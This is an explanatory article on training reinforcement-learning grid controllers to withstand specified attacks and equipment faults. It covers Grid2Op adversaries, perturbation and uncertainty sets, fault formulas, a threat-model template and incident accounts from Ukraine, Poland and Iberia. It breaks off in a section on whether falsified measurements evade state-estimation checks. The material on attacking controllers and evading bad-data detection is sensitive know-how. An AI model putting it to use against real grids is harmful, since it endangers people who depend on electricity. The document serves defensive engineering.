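# Training reinforcement-learning controllers to withstand specified attacks and equipment faults

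## The controller, the grid and the ways they are disturbed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a long series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. When the decisions run a physical system such as a robot, a set of traffic signals or a power grid, engineers call the program a controller. Ordinary training prepares a controller for the conditions it met while learning. Robust training adds a defined set of attacks or equipment failures and aims to produce a controller that keeps working through all of them. Researchers have tried this most openly on transmission grids, the networks of high-voltage lines that carry electricity from power stations to towns. A grid controller is also a convenient example for learning the vocabulary.

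### A controller that acts every five minutes

RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, publishes a free grid simulator called Grid2Op and has organised a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, for programs that control simulated grids. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how the simulation advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller receives a list of numbers giving the flow on every line, the output of every generator, the demand at every connection point and the position of the switches. It then chooses an action, such as disconnecting a line or doing nothing. The simulator calculates the new flows and returns the next list, along with a single number called the reward.

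The designers specify what they want from the controller only through the reward they choose. In *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op with the help of several grid operators, the reward is the sum of three terms. The first is a small bonus for every step on which the grid is still running. The second increases the reward when the lines have spare capacity and reduces it when they are overloaded. The third is a penalty for expensive actions and for energy lost in transmission. Each episode, or run of the simulation, lasts a simulated month and involves more than 8,000 consecutive decisions.

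The state is the actual condition of the grid at a given moment, and the observation is the data the controller receives. The distinction matters when a sensor breaks or somebody tampers with one. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the observation into an action. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

The standard mathematical form for all this is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and a distribution $p_0$ from which the starting state comes. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next; earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each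 state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away (a little over eight hours of grid time) counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. For cases where the controller cannot observe the whole state, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) adds an observation function $O(x \mid s)$, the probability of receiving observation $x$ in state $s$. The policy then chooses actions based on $x$.

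A value function gives the expected return from a state if the controller follows a given policy from then on. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy network's parameters in the direction that increases the expected return. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits how much each update can change the policy.

Controllers learn in a simulator because trial and error on a real grid would cause blackouts. But a controller can do well in simulation and worse on the system it was meant for, a problem Schott and colleagues call the reality gap. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work. Their demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic, and their largest grid has 118 substations, whereas a real operator may have to manage hundreds or thousands of nodes.

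### How one lost line becomes a blackout

Current heats a power line. A line that carries too much current for too long sags towards the ground or damages the equipment around it, so each line has a thermal limit. Line loading is the current divided by that limit, and a line is overloaded when its loading exceeds 1. In *RL2Grid*, the simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps.

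Power spreads over every available path in a grid in proportions set by physics, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen town. When one path is lost, its share moves onto the others. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), the final report of an expert panel convened by the association of European grid operators, includes a typical planning calculation. At 9:30 on the morning of the incident, the loss of one 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro would have raised the loading on a smaller line in Albania from 68 to 112 percent. The operators had prepared a remedy for that case.

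Instead, at 12:09, in extreme heat, another 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro short-circuited against vegetation that had grown too close to it. Twelve minutes later the line between Albania and Greece did the same. The flow shifted onto weaker lines, and within 33 seconds of the second loss automatic protection had disconnected three of them for carrying too much current. The voltage across the region was already falling, and about two minutes later it collapsed. Bosnia and Herzegovina lost all of its demand, Albania 97 percent, Montenegro 72 percent and Croatia 26 percent. Overloads were only part of the cause, since the region also had too little equipment to hold the voltage up. Engineers call a chain in which one disconnection causes the next a cascade. The cascade behind the North American blackout of August 2003 hit an area of about 50 million people, according to *Causes of the August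 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

A controller that acts every five minutes would have had two or three chances to act between the first loss and the second, and none during the 33 seconds when the three lines dropped out. It therefore has to do most of its useful work before the damaging event.

The N-1 criterion requires a grid to keep operating after the loss of any single component. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes how operators apply it: they simulate the loss of each line in the hours ahead and check that the rest of the grid would keep operating. In June 2024 the grid stopped meeting the criterion at 12:09, with the first loss, and nobody noticed. ENTSO-E attributes this to the limits of what each operator could observe. Montenegro's operator, for example, represented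 the Albania–Greece line only as an injection of power at the edge of its own model, so it did not test for the loss of that line.

A controller has two main ways to relieve a loaded line: topology actions and redispatch. A topology action changes how lines and equipment connect. It can switch a line in or out, or it can split a substation by moving some of the equipment from one metal bar, called a busbar, to a second, which turns one junction into two and reroutes the flow. These actions cost almost nothing, but there are very many of them. Marchesini and colleagues count 55 possible arrangements at a substation with seven attached elements, and over 65,000 at some substations in their larger grids. Redispatch orders some generators to produce more and others less. It needs only one number per generator, so the options are much easier to search, but somebody has to pay for the extra fuel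 and compensate the plant owners.

By default, Grid2Op does not require N-1 security. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that its basic rules do not account for unexpected losses, and that the competitions came closer to that standard by adding an adversary, a program that disconnects lines while the controller is working.

### Three things that can go wrong

A false measurement gives the controller wrong information about a grid that still behaves as it did in training. Suppose a line is at 105 percent loading and its sensor reports 80 percent. Many grid controllers take no action while every line's reported loading is below a threshold (95 percent in *RL2Grid*), so the controller does nothing, and the overloaded line disconnects a few steps later.

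Suppose every sensor is accurate, but a storm has brought down a line. The controller may well detect the outage at once, but the same actions now have different effects. For example, splitting a certain substation used to push surplus flow onto the lost line, and now pushes it onto one that was already near its capacity. A policy that rarely encountered this configuration in training has had little chance to learn a better action.

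An actuator is a device that carries out a command, such as a circuit breaker or the valve that regulates a turbine. When an actuator is faulty, the grid can receive a different action from the one the controller chose, even if the controller chose reasonably. For example, the controller might order a generator to raise its output by 50 megawatts, but a worn valve limits the increase to 30.

In the notation above, the false measurement corrupts the observation $x$, the lost line changes the grid's next state under $P$, and the worn actuator replaces the action $a$. Training a controller only against false measurements therefore does not train it to handle a lost line.

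### Attacks and faults

Each of these disturbances can be accidental or deliberate. A fault comes from wear, weather or mishap. A person, or a program acting for one, chooses an attack for the harm it does. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) adds that attackers try to avoid detection and can design an attack to look like a fault. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) states that a fault follows from the physical properties of the equipment, while an attack need not resemble any natural form of degradation.

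Usage of the word "fault" varies. *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses it for any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, and treats an attack as a fault that someone induces. For training, it is more useful to reserve the word for accidental deviations, because faults and attacks call for different information. A designer wants to know how often each fault happens. Frequencies are little help with attacks, since the attacker can change them, so the designer needs to know what the attacker can do, which a written threat model sets out.

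A controller with an excellent average record can still fail under an attack or an equipment fault. In an invented grid with ten lines, for example, a policy might cope with the loss of any line except one, whose loss causes a blackout. If a line fails in one month out of twenty, and each line is equally likely to fail, then one month in 200 ends in a blackout. This barely changes the average return, so a training method that optimizes only the average does little to prevent it, yet the people connected to the grid would have a blackout about every seventeen years. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), an early paper on the RTE competitions, notes that dangerous events in real grids are also rare but still need close management.

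An attacker who knows about the weak line will pick it every time, which raises the chance that a disconnection causes a blackout from one in ten to certainty. The attacker can also wait for a day of high demand. If the controller uses a neural network, even a false measurement close to the true value can cause a harmful decision. Schott and colleagues review experiments, first in image recognition and later in reinforcement learning, in which very small, carefully computed changes to a network's input produced a wrong decision.

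Omnes and colleagues took a leading controller from a grid competition without an adversary, where it scored 58, and ran it in one where an adversary disconnected lines. It scored 19, on a scale where 0 is the result of doing nothing and 80 means completing the scenarios. This is a single controller, and the adversary was fairly mild, since it chose lines partly at random. Still, nominal performance (the score with no attack or fault) was a poor guide to how the controller performed when lines were disconnected. Worst-case performance, the score under the most damaging disturbance allowed, can only be lower still.

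### Two neighbouring approaches

Robust training optimises a policy's performance under the specified attacks or faults, often under the worst of them. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the policy's return $J(\pi)$ while keeping some expected cost $J_c(\pi)$, such as the number of overloads in a month, below a threshold $d$. In classical robust control, an engineer writes down equations for the system, with bounds on their error, and derives a controller that provably works anywhere within those bounds, usually without trial and error. Omnes and colleagues grant that such methods have succeeded in power systems, but find that they scale poorly when a grid has to stay secure continuously over long periods.

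*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes robust learning, which deals with uncertainty about the system, from constrained learning, which sets explicit limits on behaviour. The mathematics overlaps more than this suggests. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a constrained problem is equivalent to a worst-case one. In the usual formulation, though, the worst case is taken over the size of the penalty for breaking a limit, while the grid stays the same. A controller can therefore keep within its overload limit in every ordinary month and still respond poorly when a line fails.

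## Writing down the attack or fault model

No controller can withstand everything, so its designers must decide beforehand which attacks and faults it should withstand. In a threat model, they write down what an attacker can tamper with, by how much and how often, and what the attacker knows and wants. In a fault model, they write down which components can fail, in what way, how badly, how often and for how long. Either document is called a specification here. Engineers train the controller against the specification and later test against it. A claim like "robust to line outages" means very little unless the specification defines which lines can go out, how many at once and for how long.

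Nearly every entry involves a tradeoff between difficulty and realism. A controller learns little from a weak adversary, but an overly strong one can make the task unsolvable or the controller too cautious for normal operation.

### Where the disturbance enters

The channel is the point in the control loop where the disturbance enters: the observation, the action or the dynamics (the transition probabilities $P$). Schott and colleagues note that a false observation does harm only if it changes the controller's decision. A change to the dynamics alters the grid's next state whatever the controller decides, which affects the rest of the episode.

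The channels also differ in how hard they are to simulate. A programmer can alter observations and actions in any simulator, because they are numbers passed into and out of the policy. Disturbing the dynamics requires changing the simulator itself. Altered actions can represent fewer disturbances than changes to the dynamics can, though, because they can only produce effects that some command could have produced.

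The description of the dynamics also needs to state the order of events within a step. If a line drops out after the controller has chosen its action but before the action takes effect, the controller has acted on outdated information. With one decision every five minutes, this is significantly harder to handle than a line dropping out at the end of the step, when the controller sees the loss before it chooses again.

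Two further channels, the reward and the training data, matter mainly before the controller goes into service. Schott and colleagues leave the reward out of their framework because a finished policy no longer uses it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes both the reward and tampering with the training environment. Someone who can alter either channel can make the controller learn the wrong task, and adding simulated outages to the training does not prevent this. The remedy is to control access to the training software. But if a controller keeps learning after installation, its reward signal stays exposed, so its threat model should list the reward as a channel.

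*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that some authors use "robust reinforcement learning" only for uncertain dynamics, while others use it for false observations.

### How large the disturbance can be

For false observations, the standard formal object comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$. The controller acts on the false state, while the system moves on from the true one. The perturbation set $B(s)$ contains every false state that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$, so the rule is $\nu(s) \in B(s)$. In their experiments the set is

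$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest error on any single reading, so bounding it by $\epsilon$ lets each reading be wrong by up to $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a line's true loading is 0.97, the adversary can report anything from 0.92 to 1.02. A report of 0.95 or less would keep a controller that acts only above 0.95 from responding.

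This set lets every sensor be wrong at once, each in the most harmful direction. It describes an attacker who can alter the control centre's data feed reasonably well, but it describes ordinary wear poorly. An attacker who controls the sensors at one substation is more naturally modelled by limiting the number of altered readings (the $\ell_0$ "norm") and allowing a larger error on each. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the square root of the summed squared errors, so a large error on one sensor leaves less room for errors on the others.

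The units of $\epsilon$ are easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues apply it to normalised states, with values from 0.05 for a simulated two-legged walker to 1.5 for a robot arm, so a value means little outside the system it was chosen for. Suppose a grid team divides each reading by its standard deviation and sets $\epsilon = 0.075$. The permitted error is then 0.015 for a line whose loading has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 7.5 megawatts for a generator whose output has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. Whether those errors are comparable depends on the two instruments, so the specification should give the limit for each sensor in physical units.

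The model must limit what the adversary can do. Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem can otherwise become trivial, because the adversary can show the same picture in every state and the observations then carry no information. Outages need a limit too. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling*, the simulator's manual page on adversaries, gives the example of a program that disconnects every line feeding one town, which no controller can counteract.

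For the dynamics, the formal object is an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which holds all the transition probabilities the controller must be ready for. One common form surrounds the nominal probabilities $P_0$ with a margin:

$$\mathcal{U}_{s,a} = \{p : \|p - P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1 \le \beta\}$$

Here $p$ is a probability distribution over next states, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, the adversary can move 5 percentage points of probability from good outcomes to bad ones. An action that normally has a 1 percent chance of starting a cascade then has a worst-case chance of 6 percent.

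An uncertainty set can also be a list. For line outages, the list would contain the intact grid and a copy of the grid without each line that might be out, which is the N-1 criterion written as an uncertainty set.

Many algorithms need the uncertainty set to be rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently. This makes the worst case much easier to compute, but the set can then include physically impossible systems. For example, if a generator's response speed is unknown but fixed, a rectangular set may include cases where it responds quickly at noon and slowly at 12:05. A rectangular set also cannot represent a four-hour outage unless the designer adds the outage and its remaining time to the state.

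Making the set of attacks or faults too large reduces the controller's performance. Schott and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a policy that must do equally well in every conceivable environment ends up giving every action the same probability.

### When, for how long and how often

Zhang and colleagues let the adversary falsify the observation at every step, while other studies let it act only at some steps. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, treats the frequency of a disturbance as a design choice separate from its mode. Constant disturbance is usually harsher, but it is less like most equipment faults, which occur rarely and then persist.

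The length of an outage changes what the controller has to learn. A ten-minute outage tests its immediate reaction. In a four-hour outage, it may have to run a weakened grid while demand climbs to the evening peak. An arrangement that relieved the lines at 4 p.m. may overload them at 7 p.m.

A rate limit, such as one attack per day, spreads the disturbances out. A total budget caps them over the whole episode but lets the adversary use them all in the worst week of the winter. The budget is more realistic for a patient attacker and generally harder for a controller to withstand.

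### What the adversary knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the adversary has access to the controller's internal parameters and can directly calculate which small change to the input most affects the output. Schott and colleagues estimate that the simplest methods for doing this need about one forward and one backward pass through the network. In a black-box attack, the adversary sees only the controller's behaviour, and a typical method needs hundreds or thousands of queries for each disturbance. Wu and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge.

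A black-box attacker, who doesn't know the controller's parameters, can still train a substitute controller, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the original. Keeping the parameters secret therefore protects less than it seems to. Wu and colleagues report that, in strategy games, attacks built against one learning algorithm kept much of their effect on policies trained with others, including PPO. White-box access is therefore a sensible default assumption for testing, even though few real attackers would have that much information.

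The attack model lists the attacker's knowledge of the physical system separately. Grid2Op lets its adversary look one time step into the future, which no real attacker can do. This assumption makes the controller's task harder.

The adversary's simplest goal is to minimise the controller's return. Many published attacks on observations instead search for the false reading that changes the controller's decision the most. This takes less computation because it needs no planning ahead, but a different decision is not always worse. For example, two ways of splitting a substation may relieve the same line equally well. The adversary may also have a specific target, such as cutting off one particular town. That could barely affect the return of a controller responsible for a whole region, so a test that measures only the return could miss it.

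### Whether the adversary adapts

A fixed adversary follows the same rules whatever the controller does. An adaptive one changes its behaviour to exploit the controller in front of it. Omnes and colleagues write the adaptive ideal as a pair of conditions, with $\pi$ for the controller's policy and $\psi$ for the adversary's:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \,\Big|\, \pi, \psi^*\Big], \qquad \psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \,\Big|\, \pi^*, \psi\Big]$$

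Each policy is a best response to the other. If $\psi^*$ is the most damaging adversary the rules allow, the controller earns at least as much return against every other permitted adversary as it does against $\psi^*$.

Grid2Op's manual describes an "oracle opponent" that would simulate every possible line disconnection and always choose the one most harmful to the controller it faced. The manual says that this opponent is very hard to build and that the adversaries in the software are heuristics. Omnes and colleagues also chose a fixed adversary, because their competition needed its rules settled in advance and because training an adversary would have required a supply of good and varied controllers. A fixed adversary makes scores comparable between teams, but a controller can learn its attack patterns, and the score is then a weaker measure of how the controller would perform against other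 adversaries.

### Formulas for common faults

A fault model needs only a description of what the broken part does, not a goal or strategy. In the table, $u$ is the command and $u'$ is what the actuator delivers, $y$ is the true value and $y'$ is the sensor reading, and $t$ is the time step.

| Fault | Formula | What the specification must state |
|---|---|---|
| Partial loss of effectiveness, with bias | $u' = (1-k)\,u + b$ | Ranges of $k$ and $b$, and whether they change over time |
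| Stuck actuator | $u' = u_{\text{stuck}}$ | Positions where it can stick |
| Sensor bias | $y' = y + b$ | Largest $b$ |
| Sensor drift | $y'_t = y_t + c\,(t - t_0)$ | Rate $c$, and time between recalibrations |
| Dropout | $y'_t = y'_{t-1}$ while the signal is missing | Longest gap, and whether the controller sees a "missing" flag |
| Delay | $y'_t = y_{t-\tau}$ | Largest $\tau$ |

*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 203 application papers, includes a three-axis version of the actuator formula. The actuator is healthy when $k = 0$ and $b = 0$, and the command has no effect when $k = 1$. A stuck actuator is therefore the case where $k = 1$ and $b$ equals the stuck position.

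A single observed failure is often not enough to determine which formula is right. In the earlier example, a generator delivered only 30 of the 50 extra megawatts ordered. That output fits $k = 0.4$ with no bias, but it also fits a valve that works perfectly up to 30 megawatts and can't go higher, which would be written $u' = \min(u, 30)$. If the order were for 20 megawatts, the generator would deliver 12 under the first formula and 20 under the second.

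Conventions vary between papers. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) uses the remaining effectiveness, $\eta = 1 - k$, so a healthy actuator has the value 1 rather than the 0 used by Lu and colleagues. The quantity that the factor multiplies also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025), one motor of a four-rotor drone runs at 80 to 90 percent of its commanded speed. Thrust is proportional to the square of speed, so a 20 percent loss of speed leaves the rotor with $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of its normal thrust, a 36 percent loss.

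*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes stuck actuators with two values for each of three control surfaces (two ailerons and the rudder). One is a flag for stuck or working, and the other is a number between −1 and 1 that gives the stuck position as a fraction of full deflection. The study assumes that the controller receives both values during flight, for example from a diagnostic system. This is a strong assumption because a controller that has to infer the fault from the aircraft's behavior faces a harder problem. Lu and colleagues distinguish policies that receive a fault estimate from policies that do not, and a fault model should specify whether the controller receives one.

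A perturbation set covers only some sensor faults. A constant bias of 0.05 on a loading sensor always stays within $\epsilon = 0.05$, but a drift of 0.001 per day leaves the set after 50 days, so the specification holds only if someone recalibrates the sensor before then. With delay and dropout, the error depends on how fast the true value is changing. It is negligible on a quiet night but can be very large in the minutes after a line is lost, when accurate readings matter most.

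### Fault sets and fault distributions

A fault set defines which faults can occur, for example that any one generator may lose up to 40 percent of its effectiveness. A fault distribution also gives their probabilities, for example that each generator fails with probability 0.001 per day, with the loss uniform between 0 and 40 percent. A fault set leads naturally to training for the worst case, and a fault distribution to training for the average.

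*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* models faults as a set in which each actuator's effectiveness can lie anywhere between a minimum above zero and 1, so no actuator ever fails completely. An outside disturbance of limited size also acts on the system. The controller knows neither the minimum effectiveness nor the limit on the disturbance. The quadrotor study also leaves out complete failure, because it is about partial damage.

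One of the ready-made adversaries in Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* defines power line outages as a distribution. An outage has the same small probability of starting at every step, and by default outages come 24 hours apart on average. Each lasts two hours for safety procedures, plus a random repair time that brings the average to four hours. The line most likely to fail is four times as likely to fail as the least likely one. This is a fault model, although the software calls the outages attacks.

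A set of possible attacks or faults requires no failure statistics, which are scarce for rare faults. But it doesn't weight cases by likelihood, so an extreme case that will never occur can determine how the controller behaves all year. A probability distribution avoids this problem, but it gives the controller almost no training on the rarest faults. Designers can simulate rare faults more often than they occur, but should then record both rates, because the average score in simulation no longer estimates performance in service. Lu and colleagues also describe a compromise, the distributionally robust approach, which takes the worst case over a set of plausible distributions.

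### One specification in full

Omnes and colleagues designed an adversary for a 2020 grid competition that acts on the dynamics by disconnecting one line at a time. The line stays out for four hours, during which the controller cannot reconnect it. One attack occurs in each 24-hour window, at a time drawn uniformly at random, and attacks may not overlap. The adversary can attack only ten lines, which the organisers chose to limit the difficulty. These lines also go out of service for maintenance, so the controllers had already experienced losing them in training.

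The designers wanted attacks that were dangerous but also spread fairly evenly over the ten lines, partly for realism and partly so that competitors could not predict them. These aims conflict, since the most dangerous choice may be the same line every day. Their compromise is a weighted draw. If $\rho_i$ is the current loading of line $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its average loading over time, then

$$\Pr(\text{line } i) = \frac{\rho_i/\alpha_i}{\sum_j \rho_j/\alpha_j}$$

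Take three lines with invented loadings:

| Line | Loading now | Usual loading | Ratio | Chance of attack | Chance without dividing by usual loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 50% | 37.5% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The adversary is more likely to pick line B, which is carrying twice its usual current, than line A, which is closest to its limit. With all ten lines in the draw and the other seven at their usual loadings, the ratios add up to 11, and the chances fall to 18 percent for B, 14 percent for A and 5 percent for C. This adversary favors stressed lines but doesn't search for the worst one to attack. It ignores the controller's policy, so it is fixed by the standards above and resembles random equipment failure more than an intelligent attacker.

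### The same rules as simulator settings

Grid2Op encodes this model in a handful of settings. One step is five minutes, so 288 steps make a day.

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `lines_attacked` | ten line names | Lines within reach |
| `rho_normalization` | 0.2 to 0.6, one value per line | Usual loadings $\alpha_i$ |
| `opponent_attack_duration` | 48 | Four hours |
| `opponent_attack_cooldown` | 288 | One attack per day |
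| `attack_period` | 288 | Random start within the next 24 hours |
| `opponent_budget_per_ts` | 0.16667 | Budget gained per step |
| `opponent_init_budget` | 144 | Budget at the start |

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Opponent.opponentSpace* deducts from the adversary's budget at every step of an attack and blocks any attack whose full duration would use more than the current budget. At 1 unit per step, a four-hour outage uses 48 units. The budget grows by one sixth of a unit per step, or 48 units per day, which is exactly enough for one attack. The opening balance of 144 is enough for three more. In this configuration the budget therefore rarely blocks an attack, and the cooldown is what limits them. The manual's example for a smaller, 14-substation grid starts the budget at zero and adds 0.5 units per step, so the first attack cannot come until step 96, eight hours in.

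The cooldown does not guarantee 24 hours between attacks, although the manual describes it as the minimum time between two attacks. In RTE's code, a counter starts at 288 and falls by one each step until it reaches zero. Each attack adds 288, and a new attack is possible whenever the counter is at 288 or less. If the first attack comes at step 280, the counter jumps from 8 to 296. When the outage ends at step 328, the counter is down to 248, so the next attack can begin immediately, four hours after the first one started. Over a long period, the adversary still averages no more than about one attack a day. This behaviour matches the windows in Omnes and colleagues' paper better than it matches the manual, and a controller that had learned to expect a day without attacks after each one would sometimes be wrong. A team that needs a true 24-hour gap should check the simulator's log of attacks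 as well as the settings file.

Grid2Op can also run several adversaries at once, each with its own area of the grid. Two or more lines may then be out together, which goes beyond the N-1 criterion.

### A template

The example column below describes an invented attack on measurements. For a fault model, the team leaves out the entries on knowledge, goal and adaptation and fills in the entry on probabilities. The entry for deliberate omissions needs as much care as the others, because later readers learn from it which attacks or faults the controller has never been exposed to.

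| Entry | What to write | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Controller version, time step, observations, available actions | Version 3; five minutes; all line loadings; substation switching |
| Channel | Observation, action, dynamics, reward or training data | Observation |
| Reach | Components the disturbance can affect | Loading sensors on the six lines at one substation |
| Size | Limit per component, in physical units | Reported loading within 0.10 of the true value |
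| Simultaneity | How many components at once | All six |
| Timing | When it can start, and at what point within a step | Any step, before the controller reads its data |
| Duration | Shortest and longest, and what ends it | Five minutes to two hours |
| Frequency and budget | Minimum gap, and total per episode | Six hours between attacks; ten hours in total per month |
| Knowledge | Access to parameters, live data and forecasts | Parameters and live data; no forecasts |
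| Goal | Quantity the adversary minimises or maximises | Number of lines disconnected by overload |
| Adaptation | Fixed, or retrained against each new controller | Retrained for every version |
| Probabilities (faults only) | Real rate, and rate used in training | Not applicable |
| Controller's information | Alarms or fault estimates it receives | None |
| Evidence | Source for each number above | Sensor data sheets; review of network access |
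| Deliberate omissions | Known dangers outside the specification | Line outage during an attack; sensors at two substations |

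## Checking that the model fits the real system

A team can fill in every entry of the template and still train its controller against the wrong dangers. To help catch this before training starts, the team checks four things: whether the specification covers what has gone wrong on real grids, whether its false data would get past the control centre's own checks, whether any controller could survive its attacks, and whether a controller could score well just by exploiting the simulator's rules.

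### What has gone wrong on real grids

The grid competitions mostly use the specification from the previous section, in which an adversary disconnects one line at a time. Public accounts of three attacks and one very large blackout describe much that this specification omits.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA based mainly on interviews with staff, describes how the attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another. They also wiped computers and disabled communication equipment at substations, apparently to slow repairs. A specification of this attack would need to include many breakers opening at once and a loss of measurements and commands.

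A year later, attackers hit a transmission substation in Kyiv. According to CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), the malware linked to that attack could send valid commands straight to substation equipment, which would accept them. Slowik (2018) records that the substation and the area it served lost power, and that the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring supply in 30 minutes. Losing a substation disconnects all its lines and removes the switching actions that a controller would have used there.

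CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how at least 30 wind and solar farms lost communication with their grid operators in the attack on Poland on 29 December 2025. The attack took out no lines, and the farms kept generating, but the operators could no longer control them remotely. In the fault formulas above, this is a sensor dropout combined with an actuator that ignores commands, at 30 sites at once. Poland's grid stayed stable, and the analyses found that it would have done so even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

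The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with a voltage problem, not an attack or overloaded lines. Voltage on a transmission grid depends on reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how high voltage disconnected generators that had been doing this, which made the voltage rise further. A transformer trip near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

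A controller trained on line outages would have been badly prepared for the voltage rise that preceded the collapse of Spain's grid. Lightly loaded lines push voltage up, and ENTSO-E lists falling line loading among the causes. A reward for spare line capacity could therefore have risen as the grid approached collapse. Spain had reactors, which absorb reactive power, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to switch in the rest by hand. A controller limited to topology actions and redispatch could not have switched it in either. The trade outlet Digital Substation reports that the grid met the N-1 criterion in all the operators' coordination calculations that morning.

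The existing automatic defences had the same problem. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that they worked as designed, but were built mainly to handle a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. The defences could not stop a fast rise in voltage.

| Event | What failed | Does a single-line model cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Breakers at three companies, plus communications | No |
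| Kyiv, December 2016 | A whole transmission substation | No |
| South-east Europe, June 2024 | Two 400-kilovolt lines 12 minutes apart, then a cascade | Only the first loss |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Generators that disconnected on high voltage | No |
| Poland, December 2025 | Communication with at least 30 wind and solar farms | No |

This comparison somewhat understates how well the single-line model fits real outages. Grids often lose one line and keep running, but those events don't lead to expert investigations, so official reports mostly describe events that went beyond N-1. The operator's outage log is a better source for ordinary faults. Still, the table is a strong reason not to call a controller robust to attacks just because it survived single-line outages, since each of the three attacks hit several sites or a whole substation.

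*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that N-1 analysis treats failures as random and independent, while a coordinated attack is neither. The paper's main example is Ukraine, but it describes attacks on transmission substations and generation units that affected millions of people. According to CISA, the 2015 attack hit distribution companies and affected 225,000 customers. The paper's simulated adversary reduces the output of generators, which CISA does not report for either Ukrainian attack. The defence may still be useful, but a team that wants to cover the Ukrainian attacks should work from the incident reports rather than the introductions of research papers.

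Details of attacks also become public late. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also shut down a steam turbine at a heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents, though its operators kept the heat on. A specification written that spring from public sources would have missed the only reported shutdown of generating equipment in the campaign, so the coverage check needs to be repeated as new reports come out.

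### Would the false data get through?

A control centre collects more measurements than it strictly needs and uses the surplus to find errors. It does this by state estimation, which looks for the set of voltages across the grid that best fits all the readings. Write $z_i$ for reading $i$, $h_i(x)$ for the value it should have if the grid's voltages are $x$, and $\sigma_i$ for the meter's normal error. The estimator finds the $x$ that minimises

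$$J(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The differences $z_i - h_i(x)$ are the residuals. (This $J$ is unrelated to the return $J(\pi)$.) With $m$ readings, $n$ unknowns and only normal meter noise, the minimum value of $J$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom. If the minimum exceeds the 99th percentile of that distribution, the software raises an alarm and looks for the reading that fits worst.

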